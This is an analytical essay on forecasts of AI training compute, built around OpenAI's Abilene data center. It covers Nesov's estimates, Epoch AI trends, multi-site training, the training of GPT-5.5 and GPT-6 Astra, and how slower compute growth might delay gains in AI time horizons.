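Nesov checked the scenario against the data centers that companies were building. The largest Blackwell training systems in 2026 were likely to be the size of Abilene, about 1 GW, and labs wouldn't start training on Rubin chips until late 2026 at the earliest. Nesov concluded that no model could be trained with more than 1×10²⁸ FLOP by late 2026, and that even that would take 2 GW of Blackwell chips. The scenario's training runs were close to the highest estimates Nesov considered possible, but Nesov thought its chart showed too much compute for the months when labs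 would be waiting for Rubin data centers.

Dean, replying as romeo, agreed with the limit for late 2026 and said the scenario had an early version of Agent-2 at that size. Nesov also thought 4 GW of Rubin chips by early 2027 would be sudden. Dean agreed, but said that by then in the story AI was already speeding up research, so OpenBrain urgently needed more chips for experiments.

Abilene alone could not have supported even the early Agent-2. A run that used every working chip there throughout 2026, at 40% utilization, would reach about 7×10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision. To match the scenario, OpenAI would have to get the rest from its other data centers.

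### Several 2 GW sites or one of 5 GW

By Nesov's figures, the largest training system used 22 MW in 2022, 150 MW in 2024 and about 900 MW in 2026. Another increase by a similar factor would bring it to around 5 GW in 2028.

The Stargate sites that OpenAI announced in September 2025 made Nesov doubt that this would happen. Together with Abilene, they totaled about 7 GW, but OpenAI had split the power among several campuses. Nesov argued that a lab planning a 5 GW run would want a single large campus, because such a campus can handle any training method, including those that require chips to exchange data constantly. If OpenAI wasn't building one, it probably had no such run in mind. Nesov expected the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 to be about 2 GW and thought the slowdown would show up in released models in 2028 or 2029.

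This evidence is indirect, and Nesov had earlier admitted that in 2023 there was little public sign of a 1 GW site for 2026 either. So far, though, the building plans fit the forecast. Shackelford County is due to reach 2 GW of facility power by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI, and the other unfinished Oracle sites are of a similar size or smaller. The Pike County campus would have room for a 5 GW training system, but only about a tenth of it is due in 2028. The campus weakens Nesov's argument for the early 2030s but not the 2028 forecast.

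The same discussion led the analyst Peter Wildeford to withdraw a bolder forecast, that a 10 GW OpenAI cluster would be operating around 2027 or 2028. Nesov pointed out that no such cluster existed. The 10 GW figure came from a deal in which Nvidia would invest as OpenAI added capacity across all its data centers, and most of that capacity would serve users or run smaller experiments. Wildeford said the forecast had been based on a confusion. A total of 10 GW is plausible for the whole company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025.

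### Abilene never held the record

Abilene is only one site, so an industry-wide trend is a useful check. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55 and Dean's 3.4. Epoch AI's figure is based on only ten record-setting data points, and when it varied them to reflect the errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

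Abilene has never been the largest AI data center. When its first building opened in September 2025 with 127,000 H100-equivalents, Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 300,000. At the end of the year Abilene had 255,000 and New Carlisle had 470,000. By November 2026 Abilene was almost as large as the largest site, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI had projected to reach 1.1 million in July. For much of this time Abilene wasn't the largest site available to OpenAI either. OpenAI also uses Fairwater Atlanta, which had almost three times Abilene's capacity in October 2025. An estimate based on Abilene alone would have understated the largest training run OpenAI could do that autumn.

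Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents then, and Meta's Hyperion to reach about 3.7 million at the start of 2028. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if past trends held. That is about two and a half times what Abilene has.

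### Why a larger site may not mean a larger run

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its chip supply was growing quickly in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how labs train models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Then researchers found better ways to do reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model is rewarded for successful answers.

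With the new methods, a lab could get the same performance while spending about a tenth as much on pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one that had needed $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

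Epoch AI didn't expect this to last. Compute for the later stages was growing so fast that within about a year it would no longer be a small part of the total, and further gains would again need larger runs. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it named Abilene among the clusters that would add to OpenAI's supply. It noted that the forecast could fail if labs ran short of good data or reinforcement learning tasks. The comparison is also harder to make if a large model produces the training data for a smaller one, because it's unclear whether the large model's compute should count.

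By the start of 2026, OpenAI had enough chips at Abilene to exceed GPT-4.5's estimated training compute. If it trained GPT-4.5 on 100,000 H100s for 165 days, the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, the run used about 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilization. Abilene's first two buildings could perform 9×10²⁶ FLOP in 3.5 months. It is hard to say whether the forecast was right because no figure for GPT-6's training compute has been published.

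### One run across many sites

Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would be as fast as about 15 million H100s. That is four times what Epoch AI projects for Hyperion at the start of that year, and about as much as the five Oracle sites would have combined if they were finished on time. Even this comparison is generous, because Nesov counted in 16-bit speed, which improves less than 8-bit speed in Rubin chips. To stay on trend, a lab would have to train one model at several sites.

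*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) expected companies to split training runs across sites more often because one site may not have enough power. Its trend leads to a system that would need 9 GW in one place, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run using 10 GW of Blackwell chips spread across 23 sites in the eastern US, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would be connected by a total of 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. At 30% utilization, the chips could complete a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

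Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. It would then calculate how the model's parameters should change, exchange the result with the other sites and apply the combined update before starting the next batch. A batch would take about five seconds to process, so Epoch AI aimed to keep each exchange under a quarter of a second. Light would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but sending the updates would take longer because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to the run.

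This was a theoretical calculation, but companies have tried the method on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested the method between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because copies of the model can work on tasks separately and exchange less data.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power. Long-distance links add points of failure, cables across state lines need permits, and future training methods may require more communication than the links can carry. Nesov also estimated that the bandwidth was feasible for a 2 GW system, but warned that a company without an established network might struggle to get it at short notice.

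These studies make the size of OpenAI's campuses a weaker guide to the size of its future runs. A single site was a reasonable limit for pretraining in 2025 and 2026, when few long-distance networks of this kind existed, but it is a less reliable limit for 2028. Abilene and Shackelford County would be an obvious pair to connect because the two campuses are just across a county line from each other. Epoch AI's projections for Shackelford County range from 3.6 million to 4.2 million H100-equivalents. Together with Abilene's 1 million, that would be enough for a run of roughly 3.4×10²⁸ to 3.8×10²⁸ FLOP at 8-bit precision, four and a half to five times the limit for Abilene alone.

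## What Abilene has been used for, and what that implies for the pace of AI progress

OpenAI has named two models that it trained at Abilene. On April 29, 2026, six days after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that the model "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene". Only the first two buildings, with about 100,000 Blackwell chips, were running at the time. The second model, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September.

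### Which part of GPT-5.5's training took place there

"Trained" can mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, and OpenAI didn't specify which. The difference matters to forecasters because pretraining usually needs the largest group of closely connected chips. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 elsewhere, the model is poor evidence of how large a pretraining run Abilene can support.

When GPT-5.5 came out, Nesov guessed that OpenAI had used Abilene mainly for the model's reinforcement learning. He based this partly on dates. On March 11, Altman said OpenAI was training what he hoped would be "the best model in the world" at Abilene. On March 24, a news report said a model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining. GPT-5.5 came out 30 days after that report, which Nesov thought was too soon for it to be Spud.

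GPT-5.5's price also suggested a fairly ordinary model. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That was twice the price of GPT-5.4, but close to what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7 ($5 and $25) and far below its price for the much larger Mythos ($25 and $125). Nesov inferred that GPT-5.5 was about the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. OpenAI would need servers like Abilene's to do reinforcement learning on a model that big, which would explain what Altman had described in March.

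Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, which refuted the argument from dates. Either the pretraining had ended earlier than the news report implied, or the stage that had just ended was not pretraining. The price is still a clue to the model's size, but it doesn't show where OpenAI did the pretraining.

Abilene could have handled GPT-5.5's pretraining, but only just. Epoch AI estimates that the second building started operating on December 24. From then until March 24, the two buildings could perform about 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit at 40% utilization. Nesov later estimated that pretraining 2026's largest models took about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and thought GPT-5.5 might be one of them. A run of that size would have used more than 80% of the buildings' capacity in those three months, even without the outages reported that winter. OpenAI could also have started the run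 in the autumn, either in the first building or at Fairwater Atlanta.

### GPT-6 Astra

The evidence for Astra is clearer. OpenAI said it was the company's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company used these chips for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). So OpenAI has used Abilene to pretrain at least one of its flagship models.

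Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. GPT-5.5 therefore used at most 100,000, the number that the first two buildings hold. PC Gamer took Nvidia's figure for Astra to mean 100,000 server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million chips, 18 times what the whole campus can hold.

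The number of chips also helps to date the run. To use more than 100,000 at Abilene, OpenAI needed some of the chips in Buildings 3 and 4, which Epoch AI estimates started operating around May 23. By August 7, OpenAI was already delaying Astra's release for extra safety tests. Between those dates, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit at 40% utilization, and the 200,000 chips in all four buildings about 2.7×10²⁷. These figures are rough because OpenAI may have started the run earlier on fewer chips and must have spent some of the time on reinforcement learning.

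If they are about right, very large runs came back sooner than some analysts expected. In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that no lab would do a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

More chips are on the way for Astra's successors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said another 400,000 were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). PC Gamer interpreted 400,000 as the number OpenAI plans to bring online, which would match the number at the full Abilene campus.

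### How much of OpenAI's computing goes to final runs

Even a record training run uses a small part of a lab's computing for the year. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released.

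Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, although MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video model, whose training compute is very uncertain. All of these are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

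By these figures, OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only about 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill in 2024, which seems inconsistent with Dean's estimate that OpenAI used 40% of its computing for training runs that year. But individual runs could still have been very large, because a run that occupies 40% of a lab's chips for three months uses just 10% of its computing for the year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total capacity was 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and half to serve users. Epoch AI made the estimate by converting the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into chips, using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this figure against a second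 estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's cloud spending.

Abilene had 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 15% of OpenAI's total, or between 12% and 20% given Epoch AI's error range for that total. If training GPT-5.5 used the whole site for three months, it took about 7% of the computing OpenAI would use for research and development in a year at its end-of-2025 capacity. That is slightly less than the share Denain and Wu found for 2024.

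Abilene has since quadrupled, but its share of OpenAI's compute has probably stayed about the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Abilene's 824 MW would again be about 15% of that. Nesov thinks such forecasts include chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's models to their own customers. If OpenAI controls only about 4 GW, Abilene's share is closer to 20%.

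### Do labs still need giant clusters?

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on designing AI training clusters at Microsoft and is now at the data storage company VAST, thinks the largest clusters are no longer essential. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, bases much of the case on GPT-4.5. Microsoft built a huge supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor, and OpenAI used all of it. The resulting model, GPT-4.5, cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and within two months OpenAI announced plans to retire it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood believes was trained on a smaller and older machine, was much better received.

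Lockwood also had data from a couple of dozen recent production training runs. Most of the companies seemed to be training medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days, rather than very large models for months. Long runs need specialists on call around the clock, and a model can go wrong after weeks of expensive training, while a short run exposes such problems sooner.

Lockwood argues that companies are still building giant sites mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft bought land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, just after GPT-4 had made scale look like the way forward. By the time the buildings were ready, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

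Astra is a problem for this argument. It came out of OpenAI's largest training run yet, a few months after Lockwood's talk. *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so scale was only part of the reason. Still, OpenAI had 18 months to learn from GPT-4.5 and chose a larger run.

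GPT-4.5's disappointing reception may also reflect conditions in 2025 more than the limits of scale. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, You told Transformer, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for everything it did. Tying up that many for months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said. That shortage was temporary, and so were the savings from new reinforcement learning methods that led OpenAI to make GPT-5 smaller.

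Lockwood's data on production runs is easier to accept. If about 90% of OpenAI's research spending goes to something other than final runs, most of its runs will be much smaller than Astra's. Lockwood also points out that a medium-sized job that takes 10,000 GPUs a month would take 100,000 GPUs about three days. Forecasters who assume that every run at Abilene lasts 3.5 months will overestimate the compute of most models OpenAI trains there.

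### Nesov's forecast to 2031

In 2026, Nesov published new estimates of how much compute labs will use to pretrain their largest models. Nesov assumes that each pretraining run lasts three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit precision, and that from 2028 on, a lab devotes roughly a quarter to a third of its computing power to the run.

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute | Model size (parameters) |
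|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6×10²⁷ FLOP | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2×10²⁸ FLOP | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8×10²⁸ FLOP | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1×10²⁹ FLOP | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2×10²⁹ FLOP | 1,400 trillion |

A lab could train the 2027 model with all of Abilene, which Nesov uses as the example of a 1 GW system. The 2028 model needs three times as much power, more than any single Oracle site will have.

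These figures look much lower than Nesov's 2025 forecast of 4×10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 and 5×10²⁸ for 2028, mostly because that forecast counted 16-bit operations and gave the year in which the chips would be ready. In 8-bit operations, its figures would be about 8×10²⁷ and 1×10²⁹, close to the new estimates for models released a year later, in 2027 and 2029. So Nesov's view of how fast compute will grow has changed little.

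Nesov also estimated how much more capable models would become as pretraining compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028. Using a smaller fraction of the model for each token would double the benefit, but a shortage of training data would reduce it, leaving a gain equivalent to about 20 times more compute. Nesov compared this to the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos 5, from mid-2026.

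The next step, from 2028 to 2031, takes three years instead of two, and Nesov estimates that it is about two-thirds as large. Pretraining would then improve models less than half as fast per year as between 2026 and 2028.

The comparison depends on guesses about which base model each product uses and how much compute went into it. It also assumes that labs have 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data. One commenter objected that nobody outside the labs knows this, since the labs may also have large amounts of video and of code from their users. Nesov added that a new algorithm could make the forecast wrong at any time.

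### Progress while Abilene ran late

AI models kept improving in 2026 while Abilene's buildings opened months behind schedule. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Fried reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release.

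These gains are weak evidence that compute matters less than forecasters thought. OpenAI's competitors don't train their models at Abilene, and the site provides only about 15% of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's total computing was on course to grow about fourfold in 2026 despite the delays, according to Epoch AI. Forecasters would need a slowdown across the whole industry to see how a shortage of compute affects progress.

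### If compute growth slows

Such a slowdown could come within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing grows fourfold each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Fourfold growth would then require AI investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

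Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a compute slowdown would affect AI's abilities. They measured those abilities by time horizon, a metric developed by the research organization METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI can complete with a given success rate. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

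In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as labs devote more compute to experiments. Since both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates, the model implies:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. To test the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the formula predicts, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families.

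The paper then applies the formula to OpenAI's forecasts of its computing spending up to 2030. In those forecasts, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

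OpenAI made those forecasts before it leased the Pike County campus, so its plans may now slow down less. The model also treats compute as the only limit on better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. If research work keeps growing after compute growth slows, the delays get shorter. AI is showing early signs of taking on some of this work. OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training, according to Fried.

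The timing of the effect is also in dispute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that labs use new compute immediately, and in their model algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth within months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a much longer lag, because labs take time to learn how to do much larger runs and can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that even if labs stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate.

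If that is right, a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 wouldn't clearly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032. OpenAI could finish filling the Oracle sites in 2028, get few new chips after that, and still be releasing much better models in 2030.
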